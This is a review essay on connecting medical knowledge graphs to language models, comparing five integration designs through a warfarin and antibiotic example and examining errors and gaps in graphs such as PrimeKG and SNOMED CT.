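# Knowledge graphs as a means of controlling and explaining language models in medicine and other high-stakes fields

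## Knowledge graphs, language models and the case for joining them

A knowledge graph stores facts as named relations between entities such as drugs, diseases and genes. A large language model is a neural network trained on very large collections of human writing to produce text. People can read a knowledge graph entry by entry, correct its mistakes and trace a fact to its source, but a graph cannot interpret an untidy clinical note or hold a conversation. A language model can do both, but nobody can read its facts one by one. Many researchers therefore propose connecting the two, so that people can control the model's answers and see the reasons for them. They propose this above all for medicine, where a confident wrong answer can injure a patient.

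### What a language model can answer, and how it fails

Language models belong to a wider class, foundation models: large models that developers train once, on broad data of some type, and then adapt to many tasks. Some foundation models work on scans or gene sequences, others on words. Suri, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models sounds the Death Knell of Knowledge Graphs*, describe a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of words:

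$$P(\text{text})=P(w_1)\times P(w_2\mid w_1)\times P(w_3\mid w_1,w_2)\times\cdots$$

Here $w_1$ is the first word, $w_2$ the second and so on, and each factor is the probability of one word given all the words before it. To write an answer, the model produces a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats. The formula has no term for truth, but true statements tend to be likely because the training text repeats them. A trained model can therefore answer many medical questions without being given any facts. Its parametric knowledge is what it can answer in this way from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

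A language model can also assign a high probability to false statements. Gilbert, Kather and Hogan (2024), in *Augmented non-hallucinating large language models as medical information curators*, define hallucination as the invention of plausible facts. *Enhancing Large Language Models with Domain-specific Retrieval Augment Generation*, a paper on patients' questions about eye disease, describes answers that are fluent and coherent but factually wrong. Such answers do harm because they are plausible, and their fluency gives the reader less reason to be on guard. Gaps in the training data can lead to hallucinated or outdated answers, according to *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering on a Heart Failure Dataset*. These errors may do little harm outside the clinic, but *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* points out that in clinical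 use they may change what happens to a patient.

Gilbert and colleagues also object to what they call opaqueness, the lack of an explanation or of provenance (a record of where a fact came from and how it entered an answer). A doctor who receives the name of a drug without a reason can either redo the work, which means the model has saved no time, or accept an answer that nobody has checked. A model will write out reasons on request, but it generates them by the same process as the answer, and they may not describe what produced it. The same question can also get a different answer on another day or when it is phrased differently.

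The usual remedy is grounding, which means giving the model outside facts that its answer should be based on. In the common form, retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection when a question arrives and gives the model what it finds. The collection can consist of ordinary documents, but advocates of knowledge graphs want it to consist of separate facts that a person may be able to check.

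### What a knowledge graph holds

A knowledge graph is made up of triples, each recording one fact as a subject, a relation and an object. Gilbert and colleagues give the example of COVID-19 and fever, which can be written as the triple (COVID-19, has symptom, fever). The relation is a named link with a direction, so swapping the subject and object would make COVID-19 a symptom of fever. A path is a chain of triples in which each begins where the last one ended. A subgraph is the part of a graph that software selects for one question.

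Real graphs are so large that that selection is unavoidable. PrimeKG, a public graph for precision medicine, links diseases to genes, drugs and symptoms. *A Review on Knowledge Graphs for Healthcare* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2023) lists it as having about 129,400 entities of 10 types and 8.1 million links of 30 types. That is about 63 links per entity, so even going two steps out from a common drug would bring in far more than anyone wants to read.

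An ontology is a formal model of the concepts in a field and how they relate, typically arranged as a hierarchy. It records, for instance, that a bladder infection is a kind of urinary tract infection, so that software can apply what is true of urinary tract infections in general to bladder infections. Ontologies and knowledge graphs are not sharply distinguished. Gilbert and colleagues treat medical ontologies as knowledge graphs with well-defined meanings, and Cui and colleagues count both as healthcare knowledge graphs. Two of the best-known resources can be classed as either. SNOMED CT is a standard clinical terminology, a controlled list of concepts for use in patient records. The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), from the US National Library of Medicine, links the names that many medical vocabularies use for the same concept.

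Such resources matter because a graph can help answer a question only if the words in the question are matched to entries in the graph, a step called entity linking. Suri and colleagues worked with phrases from health forums on Reddit, where "gas pains", "painful gas" and "gas pain" all correspond to one SNOMED CT label, "abdominal wind pain". Words with several meanings are harder to link. Gilbert and colleagues point out that "cold" can mean a body temperature, the weather, a runny nose or part of the name of another condition, as in cold sores. The right entry can be identified only from context, which language models are good at interpreting.

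Cui and colleagues describe how researchers usually build a medical graph. The researchers define its scope, gather literature and records, extract entities and relations with language software, map these to an ontology, and fill in missing links, sometimes by statistical prediction. Someone must then keep validating and updating the graph. Experts do not write most of the entries by hand, which affects how much anyone should trust the entries.

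### An example: warfarin and a urinary infection

A patient taking warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, develops a urinary tract infection. The two antibiotics under consideration are nitrofurantoin and sulfamethoxazole, which manufacturers combine with trimethoprim under names such as Bactrim and co-trimoxazole. Seven triples are enough to distinguish the two options.

| Subject | Relation | Object |
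|---|---|---|
| the patient | takes | warfarin |
| the patient | has | urinary tract infection |
| sulfamethoxazole | treats | urinary tract infection |
| nitrofurantoin | treats | urinary tract infection |
| sulfamethoxazole | inhibits | CYP2C9 |
| CYP2C9 | breaks down | warfarin |
| warfarin | can cause | bleeding |

CYP2C9 is a liver enzyme. A path of three triples runs from sulfamethoxazole through CYP2C9 and warfarin to bleeding, and no such path starts from nitrofurantoin. Based on this graph, nitrofurantoin is the better choice. A person or program still has to supply the reasoning that blocking an enzyme that clears a drug leaves more of the drug in the blood, and that more warfarin causes more bleeding.

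The decisive fact in a graph is the triple or triples without which the graph does not yield the answer. Here, (sulfamethoxazole, inhibits, CYP2C9) is one such triple, because without it the two antibiotics would look the same in the graph.

The official labels support this pharmacology. RemedyRepack's *Warfarin Sodium tablets (crystalline), for oral use* (2026) carries a boxed warning of major or fatal bleeding. It names CYP2C9 as the enzyme that metabolizes the more potent of warfarin's two mirror-image forms, and it lists co-trimoxazole among the enzyme's inhibitors. The label for the injected form of the antibiotic, FDA's *BACTRIM (sulfamethoxazole and trimethoprim) injection, for intravenous use*, identifies sulfamethoxazole as the component that inhibits CYP2C9 and notes reports of slower clotting in patients on warfarin. Its advice is harder to express as a triple, because the general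 text tells doctors to avoid combining the antibiotic with drugs that CYP2C9 metabolizes, while the warfarin entry recommends only monitoring.

Nitrofurantoin is also suitable only under certain conditions. The *Summary of Product Characteristics* for Macrobid, a brand of the drug, restricts it to uncomplicated bladder infections and excludes kidney infections. The label text at DrugCentral rules it out for patients whose creatinine clearance, a measure of how well the kidneys filter the blood, is under 60 mL per minute. The patient also still needs monitoring, even though the triples contain no path from nitrofurantoin to bleeding. According to the warfarin label, doctors should follow the INR, a standardized measure of how slowly blood clots, closely whenever a patient on warfarin starts or stops any antibiotic. A good answer would therefore recommend nitrofurantoin with extra INR checks,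 provided the infection is confined to the bladder and the kidneys work well enough. The seven triples support the choice of drug but not the conditions or the extra checks.

### From replacing graphs to joining them

One early response to language models was that they made graphs unnecessary. Suri and colleagues at the health-services company Optum argued that graphs such as SNOMED CT take expensive experts a long time to build, and that a language model offers the same functionality. As evidence, they used a small model trained on health forums to turn everyday medical phrases into lists of 768 numbers, and found that the lists for synonyms were close together. The phrase nearest the middle of the tachycardia group was "heart racing", and for type 2 diabetes it was "T2 diabetes".

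That experiment is a fair demonstration of one job that a graph does, but it leaves out relations such as an enzyme breaking down a drug, which the warfarin example depends on. It also took its synonym groups from SNOMED CT and needed people to mark out the clusters, so it relied on the kind of work it was meant to replace. *Recent Advances in Leveraging AI for Scalable and Extensible Biomedical Knowledge Management* (Zhang, Idnay and Weng, 2026) cites later work on the broader idea by Azam and colleagues, who argued that researchers can mine language models as if they were biological knowledge graphs and surveyed 21 models on relations between genes.

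Gilbert and colleagues took the other side in 2024, arguing that language models and knowledge graphs could compensate for each other's weaknesses in tackling medicine's "communication problem", the difficulty of recording medical information reliably and moving it between systems. They rated a language model alone, a graph alone and the two together on twelve properties. The model alone scored badly on hallucination, opaqueness and consistency. The graph alone scored well on those but badly on ease of use and interpreting context. They judged the model alone suitable only for low-risk tasks, but thought the combination might suit moderate-risk ones. Gilbert, who works on medical device regulation, added in *Large Language Models in Medicine*, a statement from his institute, EKFZ for Digital Health, that combined systems are more likely to win early approval from conservative regulators.

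These ratings are the opinions of three well-placed people, published in a viewpoint paper that contains no experiments. In the title they promise models that do not hallucinate, but in the text they concede that the combination may still produce important inaccuracies. They recommend quality checks, sign-off by a physician and labels showing how reliable each item is. Their ratings are also more modest than much of what followed, giving the combination no advantage on three of the twelve properties (stale information, bias and cost).

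Staleness is a surprising item to find there, since later advocates count freshness among a graph's main attractions. In *Position*, a review of what graphs can do for language models, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) put an up-to-date source of knowledge first on their list. Both views are defensible, because changing one triple by hand is quick but building a graph from new text is slow. Wang and colleagues cite a system that needed 281 minutes to index a million tokens (word fragments) with GPT-4, and they report that most systems run on static snapshots because indexing is so slow. Newer methods are much faster, but a graph still lacks any information that has appeared since its last update.

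The cancer consortium KATY (Knowledge at the Tips of your Fingers) had the more specific aim of recommending treatment for metastatic clear cell renal cell carcinoma, the most common kidney cancer. Patients respond very differently to the drugs that guidelines recommend, and most eventually get worse and have to switch. *Leveraging knowledge for explainable AI in personalized cancer treatment* (Daghir-Wojtkowiak, Alfaro and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned system in which a doctor uploads a patient's test results and receives a recommended treatment, with an explanation drawn from a knowledge graph of trial data and molecular measurements.

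KATY is relevant here, with two reservations. Its core is a neural network trained on that trial and molecular data, not a language model, although the consortium suggests that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3, since superseded, might one day supply auditable rationales. The explanations are also post hoc, since the graph is used to explain a prediction only after the network has made it. The design also allows the network's outputs to refine the graph, so the graph could come to contain some of the predictions it is used to explain. The paper reports no results, and the consortium acknowledges that a systematic study of explanations within particular diseases is still missing.

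Language models have become far stronger since 2023, which has changed the reasons for using a graph. Any current model's training text will contain many accounts of the interaction between warfarin and sulfamethoxazole, and the model may well give the right advice without a graph. For well-documented facts like this one, the case for a graph now depends less on answering questions the model can't and more on controlling and explaining its answers. These benefits are harder to demonstrate than a higher score on a medical exam.

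### Five premises

The case for joining a graph to a language model comes down to five premises.

1. The graph holds the relevant facts correctly.
2. The decisive facts reach the model.
3. The answer depends on them.
4. What the system displays is what the answer depended on.
5. A clinician can use the display to catch mistakes.

Each can fail even when the ones before it hold. The graph may lack the triple on sulfamethoxazole and CYP2C9, or have it wrong. If the triple is there and correct, the software may still link "Bactrim" to the wrong entity, or select a subgraph that leaves the triple out. Even if the triple reaches the model, it may make no difference, because the model would have given the same answer from its parametric knowledge. This interaction is a useful example because it is so familiar that a correct recommendation doesn't show whether the triple made a difference. To find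 out, one can remove the triple, or replace it with a false one in which nitrofurantoin inhibits the enzyme, and see whether the recommendation changes.

Software can display the path from sulfamethoxazole to bleeding whether or not that path helped produce the answer. Even an accurate display is no use if the doctor has no time to read it, or finds a path behind a wrong answer as convincing as one behind a right answer.

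Control needs the first three premises. Suppose a hospital pharmacist corrects an entry on a drug interaction and expects every later answer to respect the correction. The new entry has to be right, it has to reach the model, and the answer has to follow it, but nobody needs to see a path. Explanation needs all five premises if it means what the proposals intend, a reason that a doctor can both rely on and check. A faithful display of a wrong triple could still help by making the error visible to an alert doctor, but the doctor would have to correct it from their own knowledge.

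The risk of failure also compounds across the premises. If each premise held in 90 percent of the cases where all the earlier ones held (an invented figure), the first three would all hold in 73 percent of cases, and all five in 59 percent. A system whose graph, retrieval and display each did well on separate tests could therefore still give a doctor a sound explanation in little more than half of cases.

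A bank or a law firm that connects a model to a store of checked facts relies on the same five premises. Medicine is the main case because most of the evidence comes from it. The field had large shared vocabularies well before language models arrived, and outsiders can check a triple against official documents such as drug labels. There is also a lot of research. Zhang and colleagues searched a single medical database for work on representing knowledge and found 327 relevant studies from a period of less than fourteen months.

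## How a graph is connected to a language model

The second and third premises are that the decisive facts reach the model and that the answer depends on them. Whether they hold depends on how engineers connect the graph to the model. The five main ways are to put triples in the model's prompt, let the model explore the graph, have it write a database query, limit the words it may generate, and train it on paths taken from a graph. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts the operations in such systems by which component does the computing. The important component here is the one that writes the final answer. An answer that a program computes from triples depends on them by construction, but if a model writes the answer after reading the triples, someone has to test whether the answer depends on them.

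The same question can be put to all five: should a doctor prescribe nitrofurantoin or sulfamethoxazole to a patient on warfarin who has a urinary tract infection?

### Retrieved triples in the prompt

In the simplest design, software selects part of the graph, turns it into text and adds it to the model's prompt. The software usually selects by similarity. An embedding model converts the question and each entity and relation in the graph into a list of numbers, and the software keeps the entities and relations whose lists are closest to the question's.

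*DAGR* (Six, Dufraisse and de Chalendar, 2025) adds two refinements. A language model first breaks a complicated question into sub-questions, and the software scores each graph entry by a weighted average of its similarity to the current sub-question and to the original question, which keeps the search close to the original question. An algorithm then joins the selected entries into one connected subgraph of limited size. The answering model receives the merged result both as text and as numbers from a separate network that encodes graphs. *DAGR* leaves the answers to the sub-questions out of the final prompt, because one early mistake in those answers can force a wrong final answer.

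Similarity to the question is a poor way to find the decisive fact in the warfarin case, the triple (sulfamethoxazole, inhibits, CYP2C9). This triple shares only one word with the question, which never mentions the enzyme, while the triples saying that each antibiotic treats urinary tract infection share several. The joining step may also miss it, because four of the seven triples already connect all five entities named in the question (the patient, warfarin, the infection and the two antibiotics) without including the enzyme. Whether the decisive fact reaches the model can depend on something as incidental as where the patient's own triples are stored. If they were in a separate record system, the only link between warfarin and the antibiotics would run through CYP2C9, and the same algorithm would select the decisive fact.

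A medical variant searches cause-and-effect relations first. In *Causal Graphs Meet Thoughts*, Luo, Zhang and Li (2025) have the model draft its reasoning as a chain of short steps. Software recognizes the medical entities in each step and looks for a path from one step to the next, first in a reduced graph that holds only causal relations, then in the full graph if it finds none. The model receives the best-scoring paths along with its draft and writes the answer. The paper reports gains of up to 10 percentage points on two medical data sets. The reduced graph would probably keep a relation like "inhibits", which helps. But the software only looks for paths between steps in the draft, so if the draft never puts sulfamethoxazole next to warfarin, the software won't search for the path between them.

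In all these systems the language model writes the final answer, and it doesn't have to follow the triples it is given. When *ReGraM* (2026), a medical question-answering system, finds no relevant facts in the graph, it prompts the model to give a plausible answer that begins with the words "Based on general knowledge". The label is useful to a careful reader, but the doctor still gets an answer that isn't based on the graph.

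### An agent that explores the graph

Retrieval of this kind selects what the model will read before the model starts work on the final answer. Alternatively, the model can direct the search as an agent, which takes actions in a loop and uses each result to choose the next action. *Think-on-Graph* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced this design.

The loop begins when the model picks out the entities in the question. Software lists every relation attached to them, in either direction, and the model keeps the most promising. Software then looks up the entities at the other end of those relations, and the model prunes again. At the end of the round the model judges whether the paths collected so far are enough to answer the question. If they are, it writes the answer, and otherwise the search goes one step deeper, up to a fixed limit. The system keeps $N$ paths alive at once. Each round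 therefore takes at most $N$ model calls to prune relations, $N$ to prune entities and one to judge, and the answer takes one more, so a search of depth $D$ needs at most

$$2ND+D+1$$

calls. With the standard setting of three paths and three rounds, that is 22.

The warfarin question needs two rounds, which take at most 15 calls to the model. The software first lists warfarin's three relations: the patient takes it, CYP2C9 breaks it down, and it can cause bleeding. If the model keeps the relation to CYP2C9, the next round starts from that enzyme, and one of its relations leads to sulfamethoxazole. In a real graph, CYP2C9 is linked to a great many drugs, but the model can look for sulfamethoxazole because the question mentions it.

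The weak point of exploration is the choice of branch. A model whose parametric knowledge already covers the interaction will tend to follow the branch to the enzyme, while a model without that knowledge may follow "can cause" to bleeding, judge that sufficient and stop. Exploration therefore probably works best on interactions that the model could have named without the graph.

The model also writes the final answer. If the search reaches its depth limit without enough evidence, Think-on-Graph instructs the model to answer only from the knowledge stored in its parameters. When Sun and colleagues examined correct answers on three data sets, roughly 20 percent rested exclusively on that knowledge, and about 7 percent more combined it with the explored paths. They present this mixture as a strength. In their example, a graph lacks the relation for Australia's majority party, so the agent finds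 the prime minister in the graph and the model supplies the prime minister's party from memory. This is resourceful and raises scores. On Complex WebQuestions, a set of general-knowledge questions that take several steps through the public graph Freebase, the better of two versions answered 69.5 percent correctly with GPT-4, against 46.0 percent for GPT-4 with step-by-step prompting alone. But for a pharmacist who wants every answer to come from the checked entries, it is a serious flaw that a fifth of the correct answers bypass the graph.

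Exploration is also expensive. Yuan, Deng and colleagues (2026) found in *RouterKGQA* that agents of this kind needed 5.8 times as many model calls on average as retrieval-based methods and cost almost 27 times as much.

### A query that a database executes

A graph database can answer questions itself if they arrive in a formal query language such as SPARQL or Cypher. Few clinicians can write either, a barrier that *Unlocking Electronic Health Records* (2026) proposes to remove by having a language model translate doctors' questions into Cypher. In this connection the model writes the query, the database runs it, and the result is the answer. For the warfarin case the query could look like this:

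```
SELECT ?drug WHERE {
  ?drug :treats :urinary_tract_infection .
  FILTER NOT EXISTS {
    ?drug :inhibits ?enzyme .
    ?enzyme :breaks_down :warfarin .
  }
}
```

The query selects every drug that treats the infection, except those that inhibit an enzyme that breaks down warfarin. On the seven triples, it returns nitrofurantoin. Without the triple (sulfamethoxazole, inhibits, CYP2C9), it returns both antibiotics. Anyone can confirm that the answer depends on this triple by running the query with and without it.

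The model supplies the pharmacology, in this case the rule that an inhibited enzyme is a reason to exclude a drug. This rule is the last condition of the query. Without it, the query is still valid and runs, but it returns both drugs. The condition also lets through any drug whose interactions nobody has entered in the graph, even though that drug may be unsafe.

The translation step has improved quickly. *SPARQL-LLM* (2025) describes an open-source system that indexes descriptions of what a graph contains, uses them to build the model's prompt, and generates and executes the query. It runs in production over bioinformatics graphs at Expasy, a Swiss research portal. *SPARQL-LLM in the TEXT2SPARQL 2026 Challenge* (Smeros, Emonet and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system came first of eight in a public competition, with accuracy up to 59 percent higher than the runner-up's. *AutoSchema*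 (2026), which describes a similar system, warns that entity matches and generated queries can be wrong, that this risk is especially important for biomedical questions, and that nobody should use the tool for clinical decisions.

Having the model write something simpler than a query can limit such mistakes. In Yuan and colleagues' system, a small trained model writes a chain of relations and a list of conditions, and a program converts these into SPARQL by fixed rules. If the chain leads nowhere in the graph, a larger model repairs it. Most questions don't need this repair, so the system averages only 1.15 model calls per question.

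Their system also retries failed queries, dropping the conditions one type at a time (text, then numbers, then entities). This suits trivia better than medicine. For a question about US presidents, it recovers answers that a noisy condition would have blocked. But suppose the warfarin query included the kidney-function limit on nitrofurantoin. If no drug met all the conditions, dropping that limit could return nitrofurantoin for a patient the limit was meant to protect, when an empty result would have been correct.

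The final answer comes directly from the database only if nothing rewrites it afterwards. Many chat interfaces pass the result back to a language model to turn into a sentence, so the model again determines the final wording. *OntoKG-EQ* (Nasir, Saeed and colleagues, 2026), a system for financial and health-service statistics, uses fixed rendering rules instead. These prevent random changes in transcription, but the output is still only as good as the query and the evidence it selects. A system can also leave the model out of the lookup entirely. *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge* (2026) compares this kind of fixed lookup with Cypher queries written by a model.

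### Decoding restricted to paths in the graph

The fourth connection acts while the model is generating text. During decoding, the step in which software turns the model's probabilities into words, the software can forbid any word that would take the output outside a permitted set. *Graph-constrained Reasoning* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, ICML 2025) uses this to make a model write only paths that exist in the graph.

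The software first collects every path of up to $L$ triples that starts from an entity in the question. In the experiments $L$ is 2, which keeps the number of paths manageable. At PrimeKG's average of 63 links per entity, a typical starting point has about 4,000 two-triple paths and 250,000 three-triple ones. In the warfarin example, two triples are enough to get from sulfamethoxazole through CYP2C9 to warfarin. The last step, from warfarin to bleeding, is collected only as a separate path that starts from warfarin, so no single path connects sulfamethoxazole to bleeding.

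Next, the software splits each path into tokens and stores them in a prefix tree, where sequences share a branch until they differ. All paths from sulfamethoxazole share their first tokens, then one branch continues with "treats" and another with "inhibits". From any point in the tree, the software can look up which tokens may come next. Building the tree took about 0.28 seconds per question, including recognizing and linking the entities.

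The model then generates a path $w$ and a provisional answer $a$ to the question $q$, with this probability:

$$P(a,w\mid q)=P(a\mid q,w)\prod_{i=1}^{|w|}P(w_i\mid q,w_{1:i-1})\;C(w_i\mid w_{1:i-1})$$

Here $w_i$ is the $i$-th token of the path and $w_{1:i-1}$ denotes the tokens before it. The new constraint $C$ equals 1 if adding the token gives a sequence that matches the beginning of a collected path, and 0 otherwise. Multiplying by 0 rules a token out, whatever probability the model assigns it. In practice, programmers get the same result by setting the logarithm of the token's probability to minus infinity, as *Vectorizing the Trie* (2026) explains. The first factor, $P(a\mid q,w)$, contains no $C$ because the software switches the constraint off once the path is complete, and the model then writes its provisional answer freely.

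A small example with invented probabilities shows the effect. It treats each entity or relation as a single token and includes only paths that start from sulfamethoxazole. The model is about to choose the first relation.

| Next token | Model's probability | After the constraint, full graph | After the constraint, decisive triple deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| is safe with | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| inhibits | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
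| treats | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Without the constraint, the model would most likely write that sulfamethoxazole is safe with warfarin, a relation that appears nowhere in the graph. The constraint removes that option, which makes "inhibits" the most probable remaining one. If the model then gives 0.5 to CYP2C9 and 0.4 to another enzyme, the path continues correctly with CYP2C9 because only CYP2C9 is in the tree. If the remaining two tokens have a probability of 0.9 each, the whole path scores $0.30\times0.5\times0.9\times0.9\approx0.12$. The competing path, from "treats" to the infection, scores $0.10\times0.9=0.09$.

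In the last column, the decisive triple is missing, and the only path left links sulfamethoxazole to urinary tract infection through "treats". The model gave "treats" a probability of just 0.10, but it writes that path because the constraint allows no other. The path is true and in the graph, but it has no bearing on whether the drug is safe with warfarin. The constraint does not let the model answer "no relevant path" and forces it to write some valid path whenever the tree contains one.

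The system uses beam search, which keeps the $K$ highest-scoring partial sequences at every step and produces $K$ finished paths, each with a provisional answer. The experiments use $K=10$. All ten go to a second, larger model, which writes the final answer without the constraint. In the main experiments, the first model was an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, fine-tuned on about 210,000 examples of questions paired with graph paths, and the second was ChatGPT or GPT-4o-mini.

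The free second model is there to disregard the many valid paths that are irrelevant, though the same freedom lets it disregard relevant ones too. When Luo and colleagues removed it and used the provisional answers directly, the F1 score, which penalizes wrong extra answers as well as missing ones, fell from 73.2 to 57.0 on WebQuestionsSP, a set of simpler Freebase questions, and from 60.9 to 39.4 on Complex WebQuestions.

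The paper's main result is that, with the constraint, 100 percent of the paths for correctly answered questions were in the graph on both data sets. Without it, the figure on Complex WebQuestions was 48.1 percent. The paper calls this measure the "faithful reasoning ratio", but "path validity" is a more exact name, because a path counts if every triple in it exists in the graph. An explanation is usually called faithful if it reports what actually produced the answer, which a valid path may not do.

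The method guarantees the 100 percent, because the software blocks any path that is not in the graph. The 48.1 percent without the constraint is more informative, because accuracy on Complex WebQuestions hardly changed when the constraint was removed. More than half of the correct answers then came with a path that the graph did not contain. In one of the paper's examples, the unconstrained model writes a path that gives the football player JaMarcus Russell's birthplace as Tampa, and then correctly answers "Mobile, Alabama". The constraint corrects the path, which then ends in Mobile, but the answer stays the same. On WebQuestionsSP, accuracy fell noticeably without the constraint, so the graph was contributing something there.

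The system can also give a valid path with a wrong answer. When asked which electorate the Australian politician Anna Bligh represented, it produced a real path about a government post she had held and answered "Queensland". The correct answer was the district of South Brisbane. Luo and colleagues acknowledge this kind of failure, and also that a graph may be incomplete or wrong. In general, the technique can produce valid answers that are wrong. *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (2026) tested prefix trees on tasks where a model must choose from a fixed list. All outputs were valid in all 24 combinations of model and data set, but accuracy varied. The constrained version was the most accurate in 21 of the combinations.

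The medical evidence for graph-constrained reasoning is thin. The system was tested on 100 questions from MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions, using a graph of about 50,000 triples built from UMLS. It raised the number of correct answers from 64 to 66 for ChatGPT and from 75 to 79 for GPT-4o-mini, and both models are now far behind the best. The path-writing model had also been trained only on Freebase, and the researchers suggest that it lacked the specialized knowledge that medical graphs demand. A fair test today would need a current model and a path-writing model trained on medicine.

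Newer methods now outperform the system on general questions too. When Yuan and colleagues re-ran it on Complex WebQuestions, it gave at least one correct answer to 74.6 percent of questions, compared with 89.7 percent for their own query-based system.

### Training on paths drawn from a graph

The last way to connect a graph to a language model is through training, before anyone asks a question. Developers turn paths from the graph into worked explanations and train a model on them. *MedReason* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) built 32,682 such explanations from PrimeKG.

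The researchers started from existing medical questions with known answers. GPT-4o extracted the medical entities from each question and answer, and software matched them to PrimeKG by exact name, by similarity above a threshold of 0.85 or, if neither worked, by having GPT-4o choose. The matching can lose detail. For example, "bilateral optic disc swelling" became "Abnormality of the optic disc". Software then found the shortest paths between each question entity and each answer entity. GPT-4o kept up to three paths per pair that seemed relevant and used them to guide a step-by-step explanation. To filter the roughly 45,000 explanations, the researchers had GPT-4o answer each question using only its explanation, and discarded the explanations that led to a wrong answer.

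On the warfarin question, the path search in this procedure would miss the enzyme CYP2C9, which is a reason to reject sulfamethoxazole. The correct answer is nitrofurantoin, and in the seven-triple graph the shortest paths to it from warfarin, the infection and sulfamethoxazole all go through the infection. None passes through CYP2C9. GPT-4o might add the enzyme from its parametric knowledge or leave it out. Either explanation would pass the filter as long as it led to nitrofurantoin, because the filter checks an explanation's final answer and not whether each step is true.

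Training on these explanations helped small models. Llama 3.1 8B's average score across a set of medical benchmarks rose from 45.8 to 51.2 percent. Training instead on an earlier collection of explanations, which GPT-4o had written without a graph, raised the average to 49.9 percent and gave a better result on MedQA (70.2 against 68.4). Most of the gain seems to come from training on worked explanations of any kind, and the graph seems to add a point or two at most.

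The trained model writes the final answer without access to the graph. In the published example, its output opens with a numbered list headed "Finding Reasoning Paths". The model generates this list as ordinary text, although it looks like a lookup in PrimeKG, and nothing checks it against the graph. Correcting a triple in PrimeKG therefore doesn't change the model's answers until someone retrains the model.

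The later *Repair Before Reinforce* (2026) works in the opposite direction, starting from a triple or path and having a model write an exam question and explanation based on it, so that the path supports the answer marked correct. This would suit the warfarin case better, since a developer could start from the path through CYP2C9, though the finished model would still answer without using a graph.

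### The five connections compared

The times and call counts for the prompt, agent and restricted-decoding rows come from tests by Luo and colleagues on WebQuestionsSP.

| Connection | Who writes the final answer | What the graph fixes | What the model remains free to do | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triples in the prompt | The language model | The facts on offer | Ignore them, contradict them or answer from parametric knowledge | 1 or 2 model calls, about 1 to 3 seconds |
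| Exploring agent | The language model | The steps available from each entity | Choose branches, stop early, answer without the graph | About 12 calls, 16 seconds and 7,000 input tokens |
| Executed query | The database, unless a model rewords the result | The result, once the query exists | Choose the entities, relations and conditions | 1.15 calls on average in the system of Yuan and colleagues, after training a small model |
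| Restricted decoding | A second, unconstrained model | Every triple in the path | Choose among valid paths, then write any answer | 2 calls, 3.6 seconds and 231 input tokens, plus training and access to token probabilities |
| Training on paths | The trained model | Nothing at the time of answering | Write any answer and any path | About $3,600 of GPT-4o use for Wu and colleagues, plus retraining whenever facts change |

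## Whether the graph can be trusted as the authority

The more tightly a system ties its answers to a graph, the more an error in the graph matters. A language model that reads a wrong triple in its prompt might still answer correctly from parametric knowledge, but a database query returns whatever the triples imply. The first premise, that the graph holds the relevant facts correctly, fails when a triple is false, missing, out of date, or true only under conditions that the graph leaves out. Public medical graphs have all four defects.

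### False triples

Heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, occasionally provokes an immune reaction that lowers the patient's platelet count and causes clots. Doctors call this heparin-induced thrombocytopenia. Fondaparinux, another anti-clotting drug, is a standard treatment for it, but PrimeKG lists fondaparinux as contraindicated in that condition, meaning that patients with it should not take the drug. A system that treated PrimeKG as its authority would advise doctors against a standard treatment.

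Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Multimodal Patient Evidence with Biomedical Knowledge Graphs for Clinical LLMs*, found this error by comparing PrimeKG with the records of 183,950 hospital admissions. For each pair of drug and condition they calculated a log odds ratio, which is positive if doctors prescribed the drug more often to patients with the condition than to other patients, and negative if less often. As expected, PrimeKG's indications, the conditions that a drug treats, were positive on average, at +1.13, compared with +0.08 for pairs that PrimeKG does not link. The contraindications should have been negative, but they averaged +0.12. The researchers then split the patients into two halves and looked for prescribing patterns that appeared in both. These patterns supported 649 contraindications and contradicted 1,817.

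Many of the 1,817 may not be errors. Seriously ill patients get more drugs of every kind, and doctors sometimes accept a known risk. PrimeKG also seems to use a single relation for everything from a strict ban to a mild caution. In *LABEL*, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) had four annotators read sentences that mention a drug together with one of its PrimeKG contraindications. More than 80 percent of the sentences were warnings or precautions, and 10 to 11 percent were formal prohibitions. Many of PrimeKG's contraindications may therefore be real cautions that are labeled too strongly.

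A language model can't be relied on to catch errors in the graph. The model that Du and colleagues tested followed contraindications about as readily when actual prescribing contradicted them as when it supported them.

### Missing triples

Nobody can spot a missing triple by reading the graph, so researchers write software that proposes candidates and ask experts to judge them. *Leveraging logical definitions and lexical features to detect missing IS-A relations* describes software that searched SNOMED CT for missing "is a" links, which place a condition under a broader category. Of 150 candidates checked, 118 were real gaps. For example, SNOMED CT did not class accidental nitrous oxide poisoning as accidental poisoning by a gaseous anesthetic, so software would not apply a rule about that broader category to a patient accidentally poisoned by nitrous oxide.

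Hao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitatively assessing the impact of the quality of SNOMED CT subtype hierarchy*, measured what such gaps do to searches of patient records. A search for a condition $p$ should return everyone whose record lists $p$ or any of its subtypes. If the link from a subtype $c$ is missing, the share of the right patients that the search finds, its recall, is

$$\text{recall}=\frac{|N_p|}{|N_p\cup N_c|}$$

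where $N_p$ is the set of patients the search does find and $N_c$ the set with the subtype. If a search finds 800 patients and the lost subtype would have added 200 more, recall is 80 percent. The loss can carry upwards to every broader category above $p$. The team tested 407 missing links and 48 wrong ones, all confirmed by experts, on records of about 7 million people. The missing links significantly reduced recall, and the wrong ones significantly reduced precision, the share of returned patients who belong in the result.

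Gaps are more dangerous in questions about drug safety, because software often treats a missing triple as the absence of a risk, as the warfarin query did. Language models make the same mistake. When Du and colleagues had a model explore PrimeKG step by step, it recognized only 34 percent of the existing two-step connections, because it often treated a failed search as evidence of no connection.

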